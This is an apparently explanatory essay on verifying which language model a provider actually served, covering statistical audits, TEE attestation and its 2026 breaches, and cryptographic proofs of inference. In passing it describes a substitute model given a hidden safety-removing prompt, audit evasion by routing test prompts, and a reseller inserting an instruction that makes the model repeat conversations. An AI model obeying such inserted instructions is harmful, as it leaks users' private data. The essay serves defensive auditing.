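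Regular reference runs would probably have found the bug sooner. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a milder fault in which, for 1% of tokens, the sampler picked uniformly at random from either the two or the 32 most likely candidates. On Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR detected both versions with fairly small batches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score missed the version with two candidates. But when the researchers counted only the highest 0.01% of scores, they could separate faulty from correct output perfectly with 10,000 tokens, which a large service generates almost immediately. The reference run must not contain the same fault. Anthropic runs Claude on several types of chip, so it could have checked text from the TPUs against a run on NVIDIA GPUs.

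Anthropic stated in its report on the faults, quoted in Willison (2025), that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers had to take the company's word for this. With logged seeds and access to the weights, an outside auditor could have tested the statement by comparing Token-DiFR scores from busy and quiet hours.

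## Statistical tests when the weights or the seed are hidden

If the provider doesn't share the seed, it could have drawn any token that the sampling settings allow, however unlikely. A low probability isn't suspicious in itself, because long outputs have one even when the provider is honest. Honestly generated Llama 3.1 8B text averages a cross-entropy of about 0.5 nats per token, so a typical 1,000-token summary has a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or one in $10^{217}$. A single odd answer can therefore make some explanations more likely than others, but it can't rule any of them out.

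Suppose the specified model omits the penalty clause from 2% of its summaries and a cheaper model omits it from 10%. An omission then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of the cheaper model, which is weak evidence if the provider rarely uses that model.

Many similar requests can separate the two models. If the customer wants to accuse at most 1% of honest providers, and to catch 95% of those that always use the cheaper model, the number of requests is

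$$n = \left(\frac{2.33\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 1.64\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}}{0.10 - 0.02}\right)^2 \approx 105$$

where 2.33 and 1.64 are the values of the normal distribution for 1% and 5%. The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation gives 116 requests, with an alarm at seven or more omissions.

The customer would have to read all those summaries and know both rates in advance. More general tests automatically compare texts on any subject.

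### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check whether two sets of texts come from the same probability distribution. The auditor needs texts from the service and from a trusted reference model, but no seeds or logits. The test has four steps:

1. Draw about ten answers to each prompt from the reference and ten from the service, with the same settings.
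2. Compare the answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the string kernel, $k$.
3. Average the counts over pairs within the reference ($RR$), pairs within the service ($SS$) and mixed pairs ($RS$), and compute the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RS}$$

4. Shuffle the texts between the two groups many times and recompute the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as high as the real one.

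If the two models are the same, mixed pairs, which contain one text from each, should agree about as often as the other pairs, and the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose the reference returns "must pay rent" and "must pay monthly", while the service returns "may leave early" and "may pay monthly". The reference texts agree at two positions, the service's texts at one, and the mixed pairs at 0.75 on average, so the statistic is 2 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. But four texts can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits give 0 and −1.5. The observed value is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, and the result is not evidence that the models differ.

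Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and 250 answers from each side, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for coarser number formats and for watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in the text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. To test models with different vocabularies, the researchers compared characters instead of tokens. This version always detected a swap between unrelated models but did worse within the Llama family, where it detected Llama 3.1 8B served in place of the 70B version in only three audits out of four.

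### The rank-based uniformity test

A verifier with a local copy of the weights can also use the reference model's logits. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and to the local model 100 times.

They then score every answer by how its tokens rank among the reference model's candidates. After "The tenant" in the earlier example, "must" has rank 1 and "may" has rank 2. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks, so a four-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1 scores 0.17. If 80 of the 100 local answers to that prompt score lower than the service's answer, its percentile is $r = 0.80$. Ties are broken at random.

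When the service runs the same model, its percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that. With $r_1$ to $r_n$ for the percentiles in ascending order,

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_j - \frac{j - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For four prompts, percentiles of 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a Cramér–von Mises statistic of 0.02. Percentiles of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78, because the service repeatedly returns tokens that are less likely under the reference model.

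Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of requests that the provider diverts to a substitute. The figures below are detection rates averaged over all shares from none to all, at 5% false alarms:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B with 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B with 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B with 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
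| The same three models with 8-bit weights | 0.049 to 0.132 | 0.043 to 0.158 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt that removes safety limits | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

For the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, the rank-based test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. The comparison also somewhat favours the rank-based test, because Zhu and colleagues allowed both tests 100 requests to the service, while Gao and colleagues had used 250. The rank-based test does, however, need 10,000 local answers. Checking is much harder when the seed is hidden. The shared-seed check detected 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens, while the rank-based test used up to 3,000 and still missed many substitutions.

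The string kernel is sensitive to trivial formatting differences. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and Model Equality Testing flagged it every time. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

### Audits of companies that serve the same open model

Gao and colleagues ran the audit mentioned at the start in the summer of 2024, testing four Llama models at nine companies. They accepted either 16-bit or full-precision weights as honest and flagged 11 of 31 endpoints. With their false-alarm rate of 1%, 31 honest endpoints would produce about 0.3 flags on average, so chance can't explain 11. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, and its Llama 3 8B differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All the endpoints passed at Together AI, which Liang, a co-author,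 co-founded. The researchers state that they didn't share the work with any provider before publication.

A flag doesn't mean the answers are worse. On programming tasks, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Model developers have also begun to audit the companies that serve their models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares vendors of Kimi K2, the Chinese company's open-weight model, with Moonshot's own service. It sends each vendor 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases. With $B$ for the number of cases in which both services call a tool, $V$ for those in which only the vendor does and $M$ for those in which only Moonshot does, the score is

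$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{2B + V + M}$$

The decision to call a tool is partly random, so Moonshot's service scores about 76% against itself with K2 Thinking and 84% with K2 0905, two versions of its model. The company set the pass marks at 73% and 80%. In November 2025, NovitaAI (72.22%) and Chutes (68.10%) scored below the mark on K2 Thinking, as did Groq (69.52%) and Nebius (50.60%) on K2 0905. Moonshot competes with these vendors, but it published the test software and half of the requests, so the vendors can check the results.

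*AgentProv* (2026) compares how often the reference and the vendor's service choose each tool, because comparing individual draws wastes information by penalizing an honest vendor for ordinary randomness. Suppose the reference searches the complaints register in 70% of runs and answers directly in 30%, while the service does each half the time. The statistic is the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies, $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. For an honest service, it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

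A vendor can fail a test even with the right weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first attempt to run K2 0905 on vLLM that produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The engine had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, turned empty messages into stray text, and rejected calls with identifiers in an unexpected format. Fixing the prompt template raised the number to 1,007. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with a component that isn't part of the published weights, so a vendor running exactly those weights can still get different results.

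Wrong settings are another innocent cause. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a newer version of the test, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to misused sampling parameters. The new version checks those parameters first. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

### Resellers of closed models

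Outsiders don't have the weights of models such as GPT-5, so auditors use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of three unofficial resellers using LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

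In trials with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real. But in two of them, LLMmap identified an advertised GPT-4o mini as GPT-4o and an advertised GPT-5 mini as GPT-5. A reseller wouldn't save money by serving the larger model, so LLMmap may have mistaken each model for a closely related one.

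Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest endpoints in the same trials and missed 18.67% of substitutions. An endpoint can also pass despite a serious problem. Both methods accepted one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro as matching Google's service, although the reseller's version scored 40 percentage points lower on competition mathematics problems. Model Equality Testing had compared answers to those same problems.

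*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten gateways, which sell many developers' models through one interface. The researchers asked 55 questions five times each and trained a classifier on features of the answers, such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. The classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service. At the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. The researchers describe these results as a snapshot and don't claim to know the causes. A hidden prompt or a shortened input could change the same features. The bills were easier to interpret. One gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices and reported token counts implied.

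### Mixed routing and recognisable prompts

A provider that diverts only some requests is much harder to catch. If one request in twenty goes to the cheaper model, the share of summaries without the penalty clause rises only from 2% to 2.4%. Detecting that with the same error rates takes almost 21,000 requests instead of 105. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method that estimates how much each answer reveals about the model, then calculates how many requests the audit needs. The method can also estimate the diverted share, but only if the auditor already has sample answers from the substitute.

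A provider can also send suspected test questions to the right model and everything else to the cheaper one. Public benchmarks are easy to recognise, and so is a customer who sends the same prompt ten times, as Model Equality Testing requires. The rank-based test avoids repetition by sending ordinary prompts once each, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it against a provider that knows the method and sends the cheaper model only the prompts least likely to reveal the substitution. Auditors could make their tests even harder to recognise by reusing requests that real customers have already sent, as long as they know the settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also points out that a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame a low benchmark score on a high temperature setting.

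### Silent updates and missing references

A developer can change a closed model without telling anyone. If an auditor compares a reseller's answers from today with official answers from last month, an update in between can make an honest reseller look dishonest. Auditors therefore have to collect both sets at about the same time. Outsiders cannot use this method to check the official service itself, because there is no independent copy to compare it with.

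Outsiders can still check whether a service has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest logit. At a temperature of 0.1, raising one of the tied logits by 0.1 increases that token's probability from 50% to 73%. If the token had already led by 1.0, its probability would have stayed above 99.9%, making the same change almost undetectable. The method needs only the returned tokens and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones. Where a service also returns token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that an auditor can detect a single step of additional training. Both methods compare the service with its own past, so they would not catch a provider that served the wrong model from the start.

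### From a service to one summary

All these tests assess a service only over the period in which the auditor collected answers. For the lease dispute, that period has to include the day the provider wrote the summary. Even a well-timed audit leaves doubt about which model wrote a particular answer. Suppose the audit showed that half of that week's requests went to the cheaper model. With the omission rates of 2% and 10%, the probability that the cheaper model wrote this summary would be 83%, so a customer who accused the provider would have a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

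## Hardware attestation of the serving software

To show which model wrote a particular summary, a customer needs the provider's machine to produce evidence along with the summary. Some recent processors can supply this evidence. They run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts and isolates from everything else, including the provider's administrators. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, about which software it has loaded there.

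Companies mostly adopt this hardware for privacy. A messaging app can encrypt texts so that the company carrying them can't read them, but a chatbot's provider is often one end of the conversation (Axios, *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*, 2025). With private inference, only the software in the TEE can read the prompt. Customers who rely on this need to know which software that is, so the same hardware can also support a process claim.

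Early TEEs had little memory and needed purpose-built programs. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the newer kind, confidential virtual machines, which run ordinary software together with its operating system. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Large models run on GPUs, so the protected area has to include those too. NVIDIA offers a confidential mode for this.

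### Following the lease through the machine

The details differ between products, but a request for the lease summary would go roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it: the firmware, the operating system, and the serving engine with its configuration. It adds each hash to a running value, $m_i = H(m_{i-1}, H(s_i))$, where $s_i$ is the $i$-th piece. The final value is the measurement.
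2. The software in the TEE generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The customer's program sends a nonce. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key, using a signing key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a build the provider has published. If they differ, it stops before sending any of the lease.
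5. It encrypts the lease so that only the holder of the private key can read it.
6. The model writes the summary. The software signs hashes of the request and the answer with a key held inside the TEE, then encrypts the summary for the customer.

The nonce stops the provider from reusing an attestation that it saved before switching to other software. The signed data also has to include the public key, because otherwise the provider could show a genuine attestation from one machine and have the customer encrypt the lease with another machine's key.

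Phala, which sells this kind of service, describes a similar sequence on its product page *Private Inference*. The check runs on the customer's own computer, which can store a list of releases the customer has already accepted. Google Cloud offers software that sets up the encrypted connection on both sides.

Some providers also offer to check the attestation for the customer. NEAR AI, another seller of private inference, acknowledges that the check is circular if the operator verifies its own machines, and now uses an Intel service that issues a signed result. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names the same service. Intel also makes the TDX processors, so using the service doesn't require trusting another company, but it doesn't provide an independent assessment of the chip.

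### From a measurement to source code

A measurement is only a hash, so the customer can't learn from it what the software does. To make that possible, the provider has to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same bytes and therefore the same hash. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, for example because the compiler writes the date into the file.

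Even a careful provider can't always publish everything. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some low-level firmware remains closed, although it tells customers that they need not trust Cohere or the cloud company because the build process and the software in the TEE are open to inspection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that outsiders can't reproduce Google Cloud's firmware because Google Cloud builds it with proprietary tools.

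If the provider keeps its serving software secret, a matching hash shows only that the machine ran the program the provider announced. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private inference, makes this criticism of Google's Private AI Compute, whose source code and compiled program are both unavailable for inspection. An auditor who had read the code could sign its hash, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor.

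The measurement doesn't automatically cover the weights, which are large (140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format) and usually stored in separate files. The provider can put a hash of those files into the measured configuration and have the software load only files that match it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the weights arrive encrypted and the TEE receives the key only after passing attestation. This keeps the weights secret from the machine's operator, but the customer still needs a hash to identify them.

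Engine settings can be part of the measured configuration too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links to a public NEAR AI configuration file whose name includes "W4AFP8", a common shorthand for 4-bit weights. A customer can read this format before sending a request, whereas with a shared-seed comparison they would have to infer it from the output. The temperature is sent with each request, so the signed receipt has to include it.

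### Why random sampling is no obstacle

The chip attests to which program draws the tokens, so nobody has to reproduce the draw. If the sampling code gets the random number 0.72 and picks "Early", the customer doesn't need to know the number, and the provider doesn't need to log a seed. Numerical noise isn't a problem either, because nobody compares the answer with a reference run, so the provider can keep its fast kernels and let the batch size vary.

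Private inference also makes it harder for a provider to try many seeds and return the answer it likes best. Suppose the landlords' association runs the service, and the measured program takes its random numbers from the chip. The association could interrupt the machine and rerun the request, but each summary leaves the TEE encrypted, so the association couldn't tell which version omits the penalty, except perhaps by guessing from the length. It could still write a preference for summaries that omit the penalty into the program. The chip would sign the measurement as usual, and only someone who read the published code would find out.

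Attestation also does not detect faults in the deployed software. The compiler bug that affected Anthropic's top-k step in 2025 would not have changed an attestation's result, because the machines were running the software Anthropic had deployed.

The signature also doesn't cover what happens outside the TEE. For example, a legal-advice app may shorten the customer's lease before encrypting it. Like a replay, the signature doesn't prove that a search result came from the complaints register or that the summary is correct.

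### Three failures in November 2026

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI providers about two million prompts containing unique links and passwords, then watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three providers for months without the providers noticing. Some of the stolen requests included a setting that is supposed to prevent storage.

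OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers but did not name them. It linked to an incident report from Phala, and Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of the three. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent none after 11 November.

Phala sells only TEE-based inference, which should have prevented the theft. But according to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode.

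A provider can own the right hardware and still handle a given request without its protection. The customer's program has to check the attestation for every connection and refuse to send the prompt if the check fails. The program can detect a bypass mode only if turning the mode on changes the measurement. The security firm zkSecurity examined the differences between development and production versions in its 2025 audit of dstack, the open-source software that Phala and NEAR AI build on.

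NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, which was running inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), to run code on one inference server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests being processed there, including confidential ones. From that server, the intruder reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users and data from 18 agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI says it found no sign of access to stored conversations in its private chat service.

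In its report, the company blames SGLang, but Miller assigns more of the responsibility to NEAR AI. The administrative functions the attacker used are supposed to require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outside request reach those functions. The attestation could not have warned customers, because it identifies the software the machine loaded, and the machine had loaded the published software, which contained the flaws. An intruder who can run code inside a TEE might also be able to alter answers or get them signed, although NEAR AI does not report that this happened.

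Public code helped outsiders come close to finding the problem. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. It noted the missing password in August and, in September, that only the proxy protected those functions. It missed the two flaws that made an attack possible. If such a server had produced a customer's lease summary in September, the receipt would have looked sound at the time but become weaker evidence two months later, even though the known attack did not take place until November.

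The third case concerns Venice, which resells private inference from other providers. The customer's program sends a public key with each request, and the TEE uses it to encrypt the answer. According to Miller, the researcher KTibow reported that this key travels in a header outside the encryption, which Venice's server rewrites on every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute another key and read the answers. KTibow also wrote that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction for the model to repeat the whole conversation. Miller's article presents this as an exploitable weakness and doesn't report a theft.

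In this case, the TEE could work correctly and still encrypt the answer for the wrong person. Any data that determines who can read the answer or what the model is asked to do must be sent inside the encrypted request or signed by the customer. Inserted instructions also matter to a customer who only wants to verify the process, because a reseller that can add text to a request can change the summary without changing the attested software.

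Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw in Venice's design. Apart from zkSecurity's work on dstack, Miller knows of no professional audit of the software behind these three services. Meta, by contrast, hired auditors before it launched WhatsApp's Private Inference, which summarises encrypted messages in a TEE. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that broke the app's privacy model, all of which Meta fixed. The auditors concluded that any input left out of the measurement, or any missing check, can become a vulnerability.

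### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that require physical access to the server. One of them, WireTap, could extract the keys that Intel's older SGX technology uses to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a machine is running. Phala responded by abandoning SGX for Intel's newer TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, though it said its own service had not been affected. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another physical attack, from September 2026, that affects TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

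These attacks are a greater concern for verification than for privacy, because a provider that wants to lie about its model may own the server and already have physical access to it. Someone who wants to steal prompts normally has to get into a guarded building first. The customer is safer if the server is in the data centre of a large cloud company that has no reason to help the provider lie, and some projects accept only machines in approved clouds.

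An ordinary attestation doesn't establish where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestations for TDX and SEV-SNP contained no real endorsement from Google as the operator. Another scheme, Proof of Cloud, uses witnesses to provide the missing evidence.

### Adoption and cost

Apple, Google and Meta run private inference for some of their products. It remains rare among the companies on OpenRouter, where Miller estimates that TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through each day.

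The leading AI labs are less far along. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, covers design principles and security risks, but *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. OpenAI said in *Our commitment to zero data retention* that it planned to start rolling out a system called Private Safety Processing in September 2026. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks without giving the provider broad access to users' data. In November, according to Miller, OpenAI said it was testing private inference. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, gave about a 70% chance that both labs would launch such a service by mid-2027.

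AI labs may want hardware attestation for their own benefit, because the same protection can prevent theft of their model weights. It may be less useful to customers who want to verify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the code and weights of their main models secret, so a customer could check that the measurement matched an announced hash but would need an outside auditor to learn what code and weights the hash identified.

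The extra computation should be modest when a model fits on one GPU. The GPU does its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers in its own protected memory, so the main additional work is encrypting the data that passes between it and the processor. At four bytes per token, the lease and its summary come to about 140 kilobytes, and the weights are sent only once, when the service starts. When a model is split among several GPUs, more data needs protection because the GPUs exchange partial results at every layer. Even then, the overhead is far lower than that of proving the computation without a trusted chip, which MIRI says slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

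## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced the answer

Unlike attestation, a cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require the customer to trust the chip, its manufacturer or whoever guards the server. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and later attaches a proof to the answer. Anyone can then confirm on an ordinary computer, without the weights, that the committed model did the computation. Until recently, this method was far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November 2026, Anthropic released a system that reduces the overhead to less than a hundred times for a 400-billion-parameter model.

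### From weights to a proof

The provider first commits to its weights. It could put them in a Merkle tree and publish the root, but a verifier who opened a few random entries would probably miss a change to a single weight. Proof systems therefore often encode the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open models, uses a code that doubles the length of the list. Two lists that differ in one weight then differ in more than half of their encoded values, so checking a few dozen random positions is enough to tell them apart.

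Next, the provider expresses the inference as equations between whole numbers. Additions and multiplications already have this form, but rounding takes extra steps. To divide 63 by 4 and round down, the provider supplies the quotient 15 and the remainder 3. The equations require that 63 = 4 × 15 + 3 and that the remainder is less than 4. For functions such as the exponential in softmax, the equations require the input and output to appear as a pair in a public table.

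The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach it. Modulo 101, the totals 63 and 164 are the same, so a dishonest provider could pass off one as the other. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum inside the model can exceed 500 million. Solberg therefore adds limits to every step so that no total can wrap around unnoticed.

A 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-parameter model require about 700 billion table lookups, besides all the multiplications. Checking them one at a time would be as slow as running the model, so the verifier uses random checks that cover many at once. Suppose the provider claims this matrix product:

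$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

If the three matrices are $W$, $X$ and $Y$, a method that Freivalds published in 1977 checks whether $WX = Y$ by picking a random vector $r$ and comparing $W(Xr)$ with $Yr$. For $r = (1, 2)$, $Xr$ is (17, 23), and both sides are (63, 143). If the provider had written 51 instead of 50 in $Y$, $Yr$ would be (63, 145). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

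The provider must not know the vector in advance. If it replaced 43 and 50 with 45 and 49, the two errors would cancel for $r = (1, 2)$ and the total would still be 143. With $r = (1, 3)$, the correct total would be 193 and the altered total would be 192. If the verifier draws each entry from two billion possible values, a wrong product has at most a one-in-two-billion chance of passing.

Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that Freivalds' check requires $W$, so a commitment alone doesn't let an auditor run it on secret weights. The sumcheck protocol gets around this limitation. The top-left entry of the product is 19 = 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. The line $w(x) = 1 + x$ gives the two weights, 1 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 1$, and the line $v(x) = 5 + 2x$ gives the two inputs, 5 and 7, at the same points.

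1. The provider sends the product of the lines, $g(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x^2$.
2. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19$.
3. The verifier picks a random point, say $x = 3$, and computes $g(3) = 44$.
4. The provider opens its commitments at that point to show that $w(3) = 4$ and $v(3) = 11$. Their product is 44, so the claim passes.

To claim a total of 20, the provider would have to send another polynomial, such as $5 + 8x + 2x^2$, which gives 47 at $x = 3$. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, so a random point almost always exposes the false one. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the polynomial has 12 variables, and the verifier repeats the random choice for each one. At the end, the verifier needs only one number computed from the weights, which the provider takes from its commitment.

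The provider can produce a proof without exchanging messages with the customer. It derives each random choice the customer would otherwise make by hashing everything it has committed to so far, a technique called Fiat–Shamir, and puts the whole exchange in one file. The customer can then check the proof months later if a dispute arises.

### What zero knowledge adds

Opening a value such as $w(3) = 4$ reveals something about the weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model. A zero-knowledge proof hides such values behind random numbers, so someone without the weights could make up a transcript that looks the same. This protects the provider's model but gives the customer no extra assurance about the answer.

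Some systems can hide the weights for only a limited number of proofs. Song explains that if each proof publicly opens a few more positions of the same encoded weights, an outsider can eventually reconstruct the original weights. Song's design checks those positions inside the proof, where nobody can see them, so it has no such limit.

### FlashProve and its predecessors

zkLLM, published in 2024, could prove an inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. DeepProve, a 2026 system whose code Lim and Yong build on, proves complete generated texts.

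Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds on one H100 GPU, or about 110 tokens a second.

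That speed depends on proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request. A full batch takes almost four minutes, so the proof arrives well after the answer. The prover also saves work by processing finished texts instead of generating them, and by using only the parameters active for each token.

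The provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads 6.5 MB for the commitment and 18.78 MB for each proof. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

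Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, so a provider that proved every answer would need a much larger data centre. Random checks reduce the added GPU time, as they do with replays. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7% to 10% to the GPU time of ordinary serving.

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, little more than one page of the lease, so it could not prove the summary of all 40 pages. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens, but with a smaller model and without hiding the weights. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents in GPU time and takes up 134.8 MiB, about seven times the size of FlashProve's proof for 1,024 tokens.

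A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference for the fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. Somebody also still has to check that the properties stated in Lean are the ones customers need. Nobody has formally verified the prover. A fault in it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false proof, but it might expose the weights.

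### Sampling at nonzero temperature

Constantin writes that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Solberg, who compares FlashProve with Sable, writes that by default a proof checks only one token, the one the model would choose at temperature 0 after the text in the window. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring the model to have ranked each token highest. FlashProve does not check sampling.

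At a temperature of 0.8, the default check would reject any honestly sampled token that doesn't have the highest logit. The looser test may accept such a token, but can't show that the provider drew it with the right probability. A provider could then choose "Rent" over "Early" every time, as long as both tokens passed the test.

FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, because the shortened text is itself a valid reply. If the penalty clause came in the last paragraph of the summary, the provider could delete that paragraph and still have a valid proof for the rest.

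Cryptographic proofs can close both gaps. Sable proves every token the model generated, the stopping rule, and the sampling. It derives the seed from a nonce that the customer supplies and computes the draw in integer arithmetic, so exactly one token is correct at each position. This works only because Sable also replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic.

### The model that is proved and the model that is served

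FlashProve, Sable and Lim and Yong's system all prove an integer version of the model, while providers normally serve a floating-point version. The two versions often rank different tokens first:

| Integer version | Model | Positions with the same top token as the floating-point version |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 90.6% and 93.2%, on two sets of text |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% |
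| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama 1.1B | 84.8% to 84.9% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and reference versions differ. FlashProve, for example, starts from weights that a third party had already reduced to 4 bits.

Lim and Yong compared the two versions of TinyLlama at 334,705 positions in Wikipedia articles. The top token differed about 15% of the time, but the share of positions where it matched the article fell only from 50.5% to 49.2%. So for many of the disagreements, either both tokens must have been wrong or the two versions must have been right about equally often. Solberg's results also suggest that quality falls less than the agreement rate implies. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals.

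Small disagreements still change the text. Lim and Yong had both versions of TinyLlama continue 16 prompts by eight tokens, and only 31% of the continuations matched completely. A complete match would be very unlikely for a 1,000-token summary.

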